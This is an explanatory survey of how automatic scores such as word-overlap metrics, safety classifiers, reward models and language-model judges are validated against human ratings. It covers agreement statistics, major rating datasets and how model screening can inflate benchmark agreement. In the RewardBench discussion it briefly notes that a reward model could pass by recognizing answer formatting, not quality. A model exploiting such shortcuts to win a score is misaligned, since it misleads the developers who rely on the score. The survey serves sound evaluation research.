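# Checking automatic scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty against human ratings

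## What it means to validate an automatic score

An automatic score is a number or label that a program assigns to the output of a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to write text in reply to a prompt. The score stands in for human judgment, so researchers also call it a proxy. Developers use such scores to compare two versions of a model, to filter out harmful replies and to train a model to give better ones, because a program can score a million answers in the time a team of raters needs for a few hundred. To validate a score, researchers have people rate some of the same outputs and check how closely the scores match the human ratings. These ratings are the reference labels. Many papers call them "ground truth" or "gold labels", but these terms overstate how reliable the ratings are, since raters often disagree with one another.

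### The three aims

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, set three aims for AI assistants: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The paper comes from the AI company Anthropic, and an appendix gives each aim roughly one line:

- Helpfulness: the assistant always tries to act in people's best interests.
- Honesty: it always tries to give people accurate information and to avoid deceiving them.
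- Harmlessness: it always tries to avoid doing anything that hurts them.

Askell and colleagues concede that their definitions of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are vague. They regard all three aims as at least partly subjective, honesty less so than the others, and note that what counts as harm varies with the culture, the user and the occasion. This difference in subjectivity affects what an automatic score should be checked against. Whether a joke is offensive is a matter of opinion, so human ratings are close to the only standard for harmlessness. A claim about the boiling point of water can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, so an encyclopedia is sometimes a better standard for honesty than human raters. For helpfulness, raters can tell whether advice looks useful but usually not whether it worked.

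The aims also conflict. If someone asks for help building a bomb to use against others, helping that person harms other people. A rater told to judge "overall quality" has to decide alone how to weigh the aims, and two careful raters may decide differently.

### Four kinds of automatic score

Word-overlap metrics, the oldest kind, count the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. BLEU (2002), a metric for translation, starts from the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE (2004), a metric for summaries, in its basic form computes the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. If the reference is "Call a doctor now", the reply "Seek medical help immediately" shares no words with it and scores zero, while "Do not call a doctor now" contains all four words and gets the maximum score from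 the basic form of ROUGE. Later metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words, but *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reports that these can still treat a sentence and its negation as similar.

A safety classifier is a model trained on texts that people have labeled harmful or harmless. It typically outputs a probability of harm, and a threshold turns the probability into a label. The threshold is part of the score, because lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 makes the same classifier catch more harmful answers and flag more harmless ones, which changes its agreement with the raters.

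Reward models learn from choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talking to an assistant saw two possible responses at each stage and picked one; a reward model trained on the picks then supplied the reward for further training of the assistant. Such a model gives each answer a number $r$, and the usual training method fits the numbers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

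$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Researchers can therefore check whether the answer people preferred gets the higher reward. They cannot check whether a reward of 3.2 matches a human rating of 3, because a single reward has no meaning by itself.

A judge is a language model prompted to rate an output or to choose the better of two. The prompt typically describes the task, defines the quality to be judged and presents the text. Judges need no reference text or special training, and on many tasks they follow human ratings better than the older metrics do. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared several scores with human ratings of news summaries in the SummEval collection. The rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation, averaged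 0.19 for single-word ROUGE, 0.23 for BERTScore and 0.49 for OpenAI's GPT-4 with a plain prompt.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT rate the coherence of the same SummEval summaries under different instructions. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.34 when it was told to give only a number, and at 0.64 when it was told to write an analysis first. A validation result therefore applies to a specific model and prompt, and changing either calls for a new check.

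### Human ratings and the basic check

Human ratings come in a few forms. On a scale, the rater scores each answer, say from 1 to 5. In a yes-or-no rating, the rater judges whether the answer has some property, for example whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, as in the interface Askell and colleagues used. Choosing is easier than assigning numbers, but it doesn't show how good the chosen answer is, which may be excellent or merely the less harmful of two harmful replies.

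Agreement rates from pairwise studies are not comparable when the studies handle ties differently. If raters use every option equally often, random guessing matches their verdict half the time when they must choose one of two responses, but only a third of the time when they can also declare a tie. A study that collects ties and then drops them keeps the pairs on which people had a clear preference, and those tend to be easier for a program too.

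Even the range of a rating scale affects how closely automatic scores agree with human ratings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. Agreement between the average student and the average model, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

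The check itself runs in four steps:

1. Sample outputs, ideally from the models and prompts on which the score will later be used.
2. Collect human ratings of each output, usually several, and average them or take the majority. (The existing rating collections save many researchers this step.)
3. Score the same outputs automatically, without giving the program access to the ratings.
4. Compare the two columns of numbers.

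The final comparison with human ratings should use labels that played no part in tuning the judge. Liu and colleagues improved their judge by having GPT-4 draft many versions of the scoring criteria and keeping those whose scores correlated best with a set of expert labels. This is a legitimate way to build a judge, but its agreement with those same labels will overstate how well it matches expert ratings in general.

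### Measures of agreement for labels

Let $x_i$ be the automatic verdict on item $i$ and $y_i$ the human one, for $n$ items. Percent agreement is the share of items on which they are the same:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{number of items with } x_i = y_i}{n}.$$

It is easy to read and easy to inflate. If 90 of 100 answers are harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless agrees with the raters 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

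$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_c\, q_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of items the program puts in category $c$ and $q_c$ the share the humans put there. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative below that. For the classifier that labels everything harmless, $p_e = 1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, and kappa is exactly 0.

Now take 100 pairs of answers, with the human choice falling on the left answer 50 times and on the right answer 50 times. A judge matches the human choice on 85 of them. Chance agreement is 0.5, so

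$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70.$$

The judge's agreement with the human ratings is 70% of the way from chance to perfect. This figure is rough because it comes from only 100 pairs. Sampling error alone gives the match rate a 95% interval of about 78% to 92%, which for balanced labels means a kappa between 0.56 and 0.84.

Kappa measures agreement between two raters. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones.

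### Correlation, and why it is not agreement

For ratings on a scale, most studies report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the points lie to a rising or falling straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks instead of raw scores. Without ties it reduces to

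$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Kendall's $\tau$ goes through all pairs of items and counts how many the program and the humans put in the same order ($C$) and how many in the opposite order ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

All three run from −1 to 1. Ties are common on a five-point scale, and a widespread variant, $\tau_b$, adjusts the denominator for them.

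The choice of correlation coefficient can decide which score looks better. On SummEval, Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval, which asks GPT-4 to rate each summary twenty times and averages the answers, with a GPT-4 judge that rates each summary once. G-Eval had a higher Spearman correlation (0.514 against 0.493) but a lower Kendall correlation (0.418 against 0.443). They attribute this to the averaging, which produces nearly continuous scores instead of a few whole numbers.

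None of these coefficients can detect a constant error. Suppose people rate five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Every rating from the judge is two points too high, but Pearson, Spearman and Kendall all equal 1 because the points lie on a straight line and every pair is in the right order. This error doesn't matter for choosing the best of the five answers, but it is serious for a rule such as "release nothing that scores below 5", because the judge passes an answer that people rated 3.

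The intraclass correlation (ICC) does register such an error. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it as a ratio of variances: the variance of interest divided by that variance plus the unwanted kind. Their model splits the rating of item $i$ by rater $j$ into a general mean $\mu$, the item's true deviation from the mean $r_i$, the rater's constant bias $c_j$ and noise $v_{ij}$:

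$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}.$$

Writing $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ for the variances of the last three terms, the ICC has two main versions:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}.$$

Bias lowers the agreement version but not the consistency version. In the example, the true ratings have a variance of 2.5, the estimated bias variance is 2 and the noise is zero, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both whenever they differ, since the gap reveals the bias.

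The ICC also has a weakness, because it depends on how varied the sample is. If the human ratings had been 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, with the judge again two points too high, the true variance would be 0.5 and the agreement ICC would be 0.5/2.5, or 0.20. This is less than half the earlier figure, even though the judge's error is the same. It is therefore useful to report the mean absolute error alongside the ICC, which is two points in both cases.

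Researchers outside AI also confuse correlation with agreement. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores reported a correlation but no intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Correlation and agreement also differ in real data on AI judges. On SummEval, Li and colleagues found a fairly high correlation between the average model and the average human rater but a much lower ICC.

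### Single answers and whole models

Item-level agreement is agreement about single answers or single pairs of answers, while system-level agreement is agreement about how whole models rank once their scores are averaged over many answers. SummEval, for example, contains summaries of 100 articles by each of 16 systems. Chiang and Lee describe two ways to compute item-level agreement from it. The first computes one correlation across all 1,600 summaries. The second computes a correlation across the 16 summaries of each article and averages the 100 results. To measure system-level agreement, a researcher would average each system's automatic and human scores over the 100 articles and correlate the 16 pairs of averages.

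Pooling all replies to compute one correlation with human ratings can give a quite different result from computing a correlation within each dialogue and averaging them. Chiang and Lee tested how well one ChatGPT prompt rated whether replies in a dialogue collection were grounded in the facts supplied. Pearson's correlation was 0.31 with pooling and 0.69 with averaging.

The system-level figure is usually higher because errors on single answers cancel in the average. For example, suppose two models' answers differ in quality by half a point, and a judge's error on each answer is random, with a standard deviation of one point. The judge picks the better model about 64% of the time from one answer each, and more than 99.9% of the time from the averages of 100 answers each. Averaging cancels only random error, however. If the judge adds 0.6 points to everything the weaker model writes, perhaps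 because it gives higher scores to that model's style, more answers will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A claim that a metric "correlates well with human judgment" is therefore incomplete without the level at which the correlation was measured. Oliva and colleagues' table of how metrics were first validated lists system-level results for BLEU, ROUGE and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval (a GPT-4 judge), and item-level results for Prometheus, a model specially trained as a judge. The reported correlations were good for all four. A developer who wants to rank models can use system-level evidence, but one who wants to block individual harmful replies needs item-level evidence.

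### Reliability and validity

Reliability means that a rater or panel consistently gives the same thing the same rating. Validity means that the score measures the property it is supposed to measure. Low reliability limits how valid a score can be, but high reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is perfectly reliable, but it gives the wrong weight.

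In the study by Li and colleagues, the student and model ratings were each reliable but agreed less closely than their reliability would allow. On the 0–5 scale, the averaged ratings of the twelve students had a reliability of 0.957 and those of the six models 0.944. Much of this reliability comes from averaging, since 0.957 for twelve people works out to about 0.65 for one. The two averages agreed at only 0.853, when the figure should have been about 0.95 if both panels had been measuring the same thing with only the noise those reliabilities imply. This gap varies by subject, although each row below rests on just 25 items.

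| Items from | Reliability, human panel | Reliability, model panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (toxic and harmless statements) | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended requests to a chatbot) | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 |

The TruthfulQA row is the worrying one because the models agreed fairly well with one another but much less with the students. A developer who checked one judge only against other judges would have been reassured.

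Validity also depends on whether the human ratings measure the property itself. A score can match the ratings exactly and still repeat the raters' mistakes, for instance if they reward a confident falsehood because none of them knows the subject. Such mistakes cannot be found by measuring agreement, because the ratings are the standard the score is compared against.

Researchers have therefore gathered several kinds of evidence. Answer-by-answer comparisons test whether a score matches human judgments of individual replies. Comparisons of model rankings test whether it puts whole systems in the right order. Experiments that alter the text, by lengthening an answer or planting an error in it, test which features affect the score and whether they should. Experiments that train models on the score, or use it to select answers, test whether it still follows human judgment when it is being optimized.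 Studies of the raters test how stable and widely shared the human standard is, which limits how highly any score can correlate with it. Statistical theory shows how far a small set of human labels can correct a large set of automatic ones, and how much uncertainty remains.

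## Where the human ratings come from

Many researchers who check an automatic score reuse one of about a dozen public collections of labels, some of which contain no human ratings of the answers. Where people did rate the answers, a claim that a score "matches human judgment" means that it matches how certain people answered a certain question about the output of certain models.

### Three origins of a label

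Papers treat three kinds of label as ground truth, but only the first is a human rating. The first kind comes from a person who read the answer and rated it. The second follows from how somebody produced the answer, as when a researcher plants a bug in working code and labels the altered version as worse. The third comes from another model that rated the answer.

Many of the labels in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, come from how the answer pairs were built rather than from human raters. Each task has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the reward model passes if it scores the chosen answer higher. This works well for code, because whether a program has a bug doesn't depend on raters' opinions. But the two answers often come from different sources and differ in ways that reflect those sources. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point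 out that RewardBench's chosen math answers put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading. A reward model could therefore pass by recognizing the format.

People also disagree with labels chosen by a test's writers. Askell and colleagues wrote a small set of paired answers, one better and one worse, to test helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people matched the intended choice 75% of the time on average, and Anthropic's reward model matched it 86% of the time. Some of the human misses are probably errors, since some of the worse answers contain subtle mistakes. Even so, the 86% does not measure the model's agreement with people, because people matched the labels less often.

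UltraFeedback, a large collection that many developers use to train reward models, takes its ratings from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues note that such data can be no more accurate than GPT-4, which scores 86.0% on RewardBench, and that GPT-4 tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. A judge built on GPT-4 will therefore agree with UltraFeedback's ratings partly because it has the same biases. RewardBench has a little of this problem too, because some of its harder chat prompts use GPT-4's choice as the correct answer.

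A single benchmark can mix labels from different sources. In *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the factuality labels come from two language models that had to agree, and the researchers spot-checked them. The labels for staying on topic come from deliberately altered prompts. The safety labels come from a rubric applied with GPT-4o and a manual check of every example. The headline score averages results across all these kinds of labels.

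Annotation described as human can still involve a model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators consult search engines and leading language models but not leave the decision entirely to a model. The paper counts the resulting labels as human. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues allowed internet searches but prohibited language-model tools. The stricter rule is safer for checking an automatic judge, because a rater who has just read a model's assessment is no longer independent.

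### Ratings of helpfulness

The oldest of the large collections is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has a helpful half and a harmless half. Anthropic hired US crowdworkers as raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork. For the helpful half, which has about 118,000 comparisons, the workers brought their own tasks to the assistant and picked the more helpful and honest response. Anthropic let them decide what "helpful" meant. It selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not test whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. At the time of that selection, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

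Anthropic's researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons from both halves. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is a kappa of roughly 0.26 if both options are equally common. Anthropic didn't expect workers to check facts. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred answers with broken web links. HH-RLHF can show whether a score matches crowdworkers' preferences among answers from 2022 models, but it is weak evidence about accuracy.

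MT-Bench is much smaller and more controlled. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to math, and collected answers from six models. Their 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. The paper fairly loosely calls these raters experts because they are more skilled than average crowdworkers. On first-turn answers, two raters who judged the same comparison agreed 81% of the time when both had picked a winner, compared with 50% for guessing. When ties counted, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

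Those votes are spread over 2,400 possible comparisons, since six models make 15 pairs and each pair can be compared on 80 questions with two turns each. Each comparison got little more than one vote on average, so there is usually no majority verdict.

When an MT-Bench rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Any vote changed this way would be useless as an independent check on GPT-4. This matters because GPT-4's close agreement with the MT-Bench votes became a standard argument for using language models as judges.

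Chatbot Arena lets anyone vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of the conversations in English. The platform later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. In June 2026 Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes.

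Chiang and colleagues checked how careful the voters were by having Berkeley graduate students relabel a sample of battles. The students checked the answers with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The voters also understated the better model's lead. They preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%.

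Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers, and they say that their study overlooks safety. Arena votes are good evidence of which model such people prefer to chat with, but they provide little evidence about specialist work and almost none about harm.

Arena votes also become outdated for some purposes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Across the fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

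A simple model makes sense of this. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and $r$ the lowest quality the voter accepts. The voter rejects both answers when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

As better models appear elsewhere, $r$ rises and more old answers fall below it, but the order of $q_a$ and $q_b$ need not change. Voters might also look more closely and notice more flaws, which would have the same effect. The rise remained after controlling for language, content and difficulty, which is evidence against harder prompts as the explanation. The same voters also showed the rise over time, although Chen and colleagues could identify voters only by network address, which several people may share.

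For validation, a label such as "acceptable" from 2023 is not interchangeable with the same label from 2024, though choices between two answers are more comparable across years. Researchers can correct for this shift by having raters judge a fixed set of reference pairs again in each period, then subtracting the change in those ratings. When Chen and colleagues estimated monthly shifts from other models' pairs and subtracted them, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

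HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses the kind of absolute rating that can drift. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 US annotators through the contractor Scale AI to rate each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final set holds 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Each response had at least three raters, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The set excludes code and non-English prompts because the annotators weren't qualified to judge them.

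Agreement in HelpSteer2 is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa. If $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that one rater scored $i$ and another scored $j$, and $e_{ij}$ the share that chance would produce, then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}.$$

In the weighted kappa, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. For helpfulness, the weighted kappa began at 0.465, reached 0.706 after improvements to the process and ended at 0.791. For coherence, it began at 0.169 and never exceeded 0.428.

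Part of that gain is real, because NVIDIA and the contractor clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, but part comes from selection. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each answer, then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In all, about half of the annotations were removed. If five people rate an answer 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, for example, the closest three ratings are 2, 2 and 3, so the range shrinks from four points to one. The 0.791 measures agreement among the ratings that were kept, so it overstates how well a new rater would agree. Disputed answers are also rarer in this set than among the answers an automatic score would rate in use.

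HelpSteer3-Preference repeats the approach on a larger scale. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared 40,476 pairs of answers. The pairs covered general requests, science and engineering, code and 13 languages other than English. The science and engineering annotators needed a relevant degree, and the code annotators had to have worked as software engineers. Everyone rated the pairs on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The weighted kappa is 0.890, again after the team had kept the three closest ratings and discarded large disagreements. The team also discarded every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid answer, so pairs of bad answers are scarce.

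Wang and colleagues found that the HelpSteer3 annotators from Scale AI, who handled everything but the multilingual part, mostly gave clear verdicts. The multilingual annotators, from a company called Translated, gave more verdicts near the middle. The difference may come from the contractors, or from easier prompts. Either way, an automatic judge that gives strong verdicts would match one part better than the other, even if its judgment were no better there. The team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so HelpSteer3 can validate a helpfulness score but not a harmlessness score.

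### Ratings of harmlessness

For the harmless half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to try to provoke the assistant into saying something harmful and then choose the more harmful of two responses. This half has about 44,000 comparisons, nearly all with the earliest of the models Anthropic used.

These are pairwise choices, so they can test whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly, but not whether a safety classifier's threshold is set correctly. Anyone using HH-RLHF should also report results for its two halves separately, because reward models that Anthropic trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other.

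BeaverTails (2023), from a team at Peking University, has separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators labeled about 334,000 question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The dataset also has about 362,000 comparisons of answers on the two qualities. Its successor, PKU-SafeRLHF (2024), has about 265,000 labeled pairs, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. People and models annotated it jointly, so its labels are only partly human ratings.

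Separate human ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness let a researcher check whether an automatic harm score tracks harm or simply rewards refusals. A flat refusal to explain how to pick a lock is harmless but unhelpful, while clear instructions may be helpful but harmful. If raters give only one overall preference, the researcher can't compare the score with each quality separately.

Civil Comments, an older dataset, contains close to two million reader comments from news sites. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had several people, commonly about ten, rate each comment for toxicity. The label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, which is useful because it preserves disagreement. But the comments were written by people rather than AI models, and the raters looked for rudeness and abuse, so a classifier that does well on this dataset may still miss polite instructions for making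 a poison.

DICES (2023), also from Google, has far fewer items and far more raters. Its larger part contains 990 conversations between people and a chatbot, most with 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India. In its smaller part, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations for safety. The data include each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity, so researchers can check which groups' safety ratings an automatic score matches.

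The raters in DICES agree very little. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) estimated how well one randomly drawn rating matches the panel's combined verdict. They found a kappa of 0.27 for the larger part of DICES and 0.32 for the crowdsourced ratings in the smaller part. If DICES had collected only one rating per conversation, as many collections do, much of the apparent standard would have depended on who happened to rate. The distribution of ratings is more informative here than the majority label.

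### Ratings of honesty

Honesty has no comparable collection of human ratings. The usual reference is the set of human labels for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions. Its creators judged about 15,500 model answers as true or false and used the labels to train an automatic judge. The answers are short and come from GPT-3 and other models of 2021 or earlier. The labels can therefore validate a score on brief replies to questions that invite a misconception, but they are a poor guide to how well it works on long answers with one wrong figure.

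HelpSteer2 has a correctness rating for every response, but it is a weak alternative because those ratings correlate with helpfulness at 0.943. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more for helpfulness now that nearly all answers are coherent. Raters may also form one overall impression and base both ratings on it. Either way, the correctness ratings add little to the helpfulness ratings, so an automatic score that matched them would show hardly anything specific to honesty.

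The time that checking takes is a large part of the problem. At the Berkeley students' pace of roughly four minutes per comparison, checking the first 240,000 Arena votes would take 16,000 hours. Anthropic chose not to focus on honesty in its HH-RLHF work because it expected methods other than human feedback to be more efficient. Checking honesty also differs from checking truth. A rater with a search engine can find out whether a statement is false, but not whether the model had internal evidence that it was false.

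### Breadth of population and pooled collections

Most of these raters were Americans, graduate students or AI enthusiasts. To broaden the range of raters, PRISM (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to be representative of the United Kingdom and the United States, and recorded their backgrounds and stated preferences. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies on a scale from 1 to 100.

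PRISM can show whether a score follows the preferences of some groups more closely than those of others. But each participant chose their own topics and saw different replies, so it is hard to tell whether two people would agree about the same reply. If participants in one country gave lower ratings, they may have had stricter standards, asked harder questions or received worse answers. DICES avoids this problem by showing everyone the same conversations, but it covers only two countries.

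JUDGE-BENCH, which Bavaresco and colleagues assembled from 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 items, covers a broad range of tasks. The items include translations, summaries, dialogues, reasoning steps, toxic messages and medical safety questions. The raters include both experts and non-experts, and the texts include both human and model writing. Testing a judge on several of the datasets guards against generalizing from a single success.

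Where the original data contain several ratings per item, JUDGE-BENCH also reports how well a single rater matches the combined ratings. This figure ranges from 0.27 on DICES to 1.0 on a set about reasoning strategies. Fewer than half of the results have one, because many datasets released only one rating per item. A model can exceed the figure, although Bavaresco and colleagues call it an upper bound. On recipes, GPT-4o correlated with the human ratings at 0.78, against 0.65 for a single rater. JUDGE-BENCH pools the datasets without reassessing their quality, and since they are public, a judge model may have seen some of them in training.

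### When a model screens the reference set

A model can also influence a reference set without labeling anything, if the set's builders use it to decide which human labels look wrong and then delete those items. The Skywork pipeline of Liu and colleagues does something similar for training data. Its first stage used human labels. Reward models and language models then filtered tens of millions of preference pairs with no further human checking. This practice poses a particular danger for a set meant to test models, as a study of grammar benchmarks shows.

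Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, worked with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. The benchmark's makers intend one sentence in each pair to be acceptable. In the English benchmark BLiMP, about 20 crowdworkers had each chosen the sentence they found more natural in 348 such pairs. In 19 pairs (5.5%), no more than half chose the intended sentence. In one of these, they split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from", which the makers labeled acceptable, and "James is apt to flee from".

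Tang and Qu gave three language models the same choice. They compared the models, and small panels drawn from the crowdworkers, with the majority of the remaining crowdworkers:

| Who checked the labels | Agreement with the human majority | Share of rejected labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% |
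| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% |
| Majority of the three models | 94.9% | 11% |

The models agree with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people does. But the model panel flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, while people had rejected 5.5%, and most of the pairs it flagged were not ones people had rejected. Agreement can be high even when the models miss most errors because nearly all the labels are right. A program that approved every label would agree with people on about 94.5% of pairs and catch no errors.

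Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught more of the rejected labels, between 38% and 52%, but it also flagged many good pairs. Tang and Qu then tested the effect of deleting the flagged pairs by running ten smaller open models on BLiMP and on a similar benchmark in Quebec French. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini's ratings had flagged. Deleting everything Gemini flagged therefore removed good pairs that models get wrong and people get right, and it raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random.

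The effect appeared again in Dutch, under a protocol that Tang and Qu had fixed in advance, but deletion raised accuracy there by only 1.6 points more than chance. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed in the first two languages. The catch rates for English are imprecise because they are based on 19 pairs. The pairs one person objected to were also hard for models, but in English and French the pairs that models objected to were harder. Tang and Qu suspect that screening models and tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but their data can't confirm this.

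The 5.6-point figure is for grammar and can't be assumed to hold for a safety benchmark, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a reference set has 1,000 human-labeled answers and an automatic score differs from the human labels on 200 of them, so agreement is 80%. A screening model differs from the labels on 150 answers, and the builders delete those. If the two programs' disagreements with the labels were unrelated, about 30 of the 150 would also be among the score's 200, and agreement on the remaining 850 answers would still be 80%. If the two programs tend to differ from the labels on the same answers and 100 of the 150 overlap, only 100 disagreements remain, and agreement rises to 88% even though the score itself has not improved.

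Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to human raters instead of deleting them, since many will prove valid and hard. They also advise reporting how many labels a model catches out of those that people reject, because overall agreement doesn't show this. Both steps require some human ratings that no model has filtered.

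## Answer-by-answer agreement on helpfulness

Much of the case for using a language model to judge helpfulness goes back to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who had GPT-4 and 58 human raters compare the same pairs of MT-Bench answers. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie unless the same answer won both times. On first-turn answers, when GPT-4 and a rater had both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two raters. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

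The 85% covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons between a GPT-4 verdict and a human vote that remained after ties were removed. The removed comparisons included every pair on which GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers. Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 matched the voters 83% of the time and GPT-4 87% without ties, but only 54% and 64% with ties counted.

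The 85% is also an average over easy and hard pairs. The six models compared ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. As the judge, GPT-4 agreed with the raters about 70% of the time when the two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were most unequal. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

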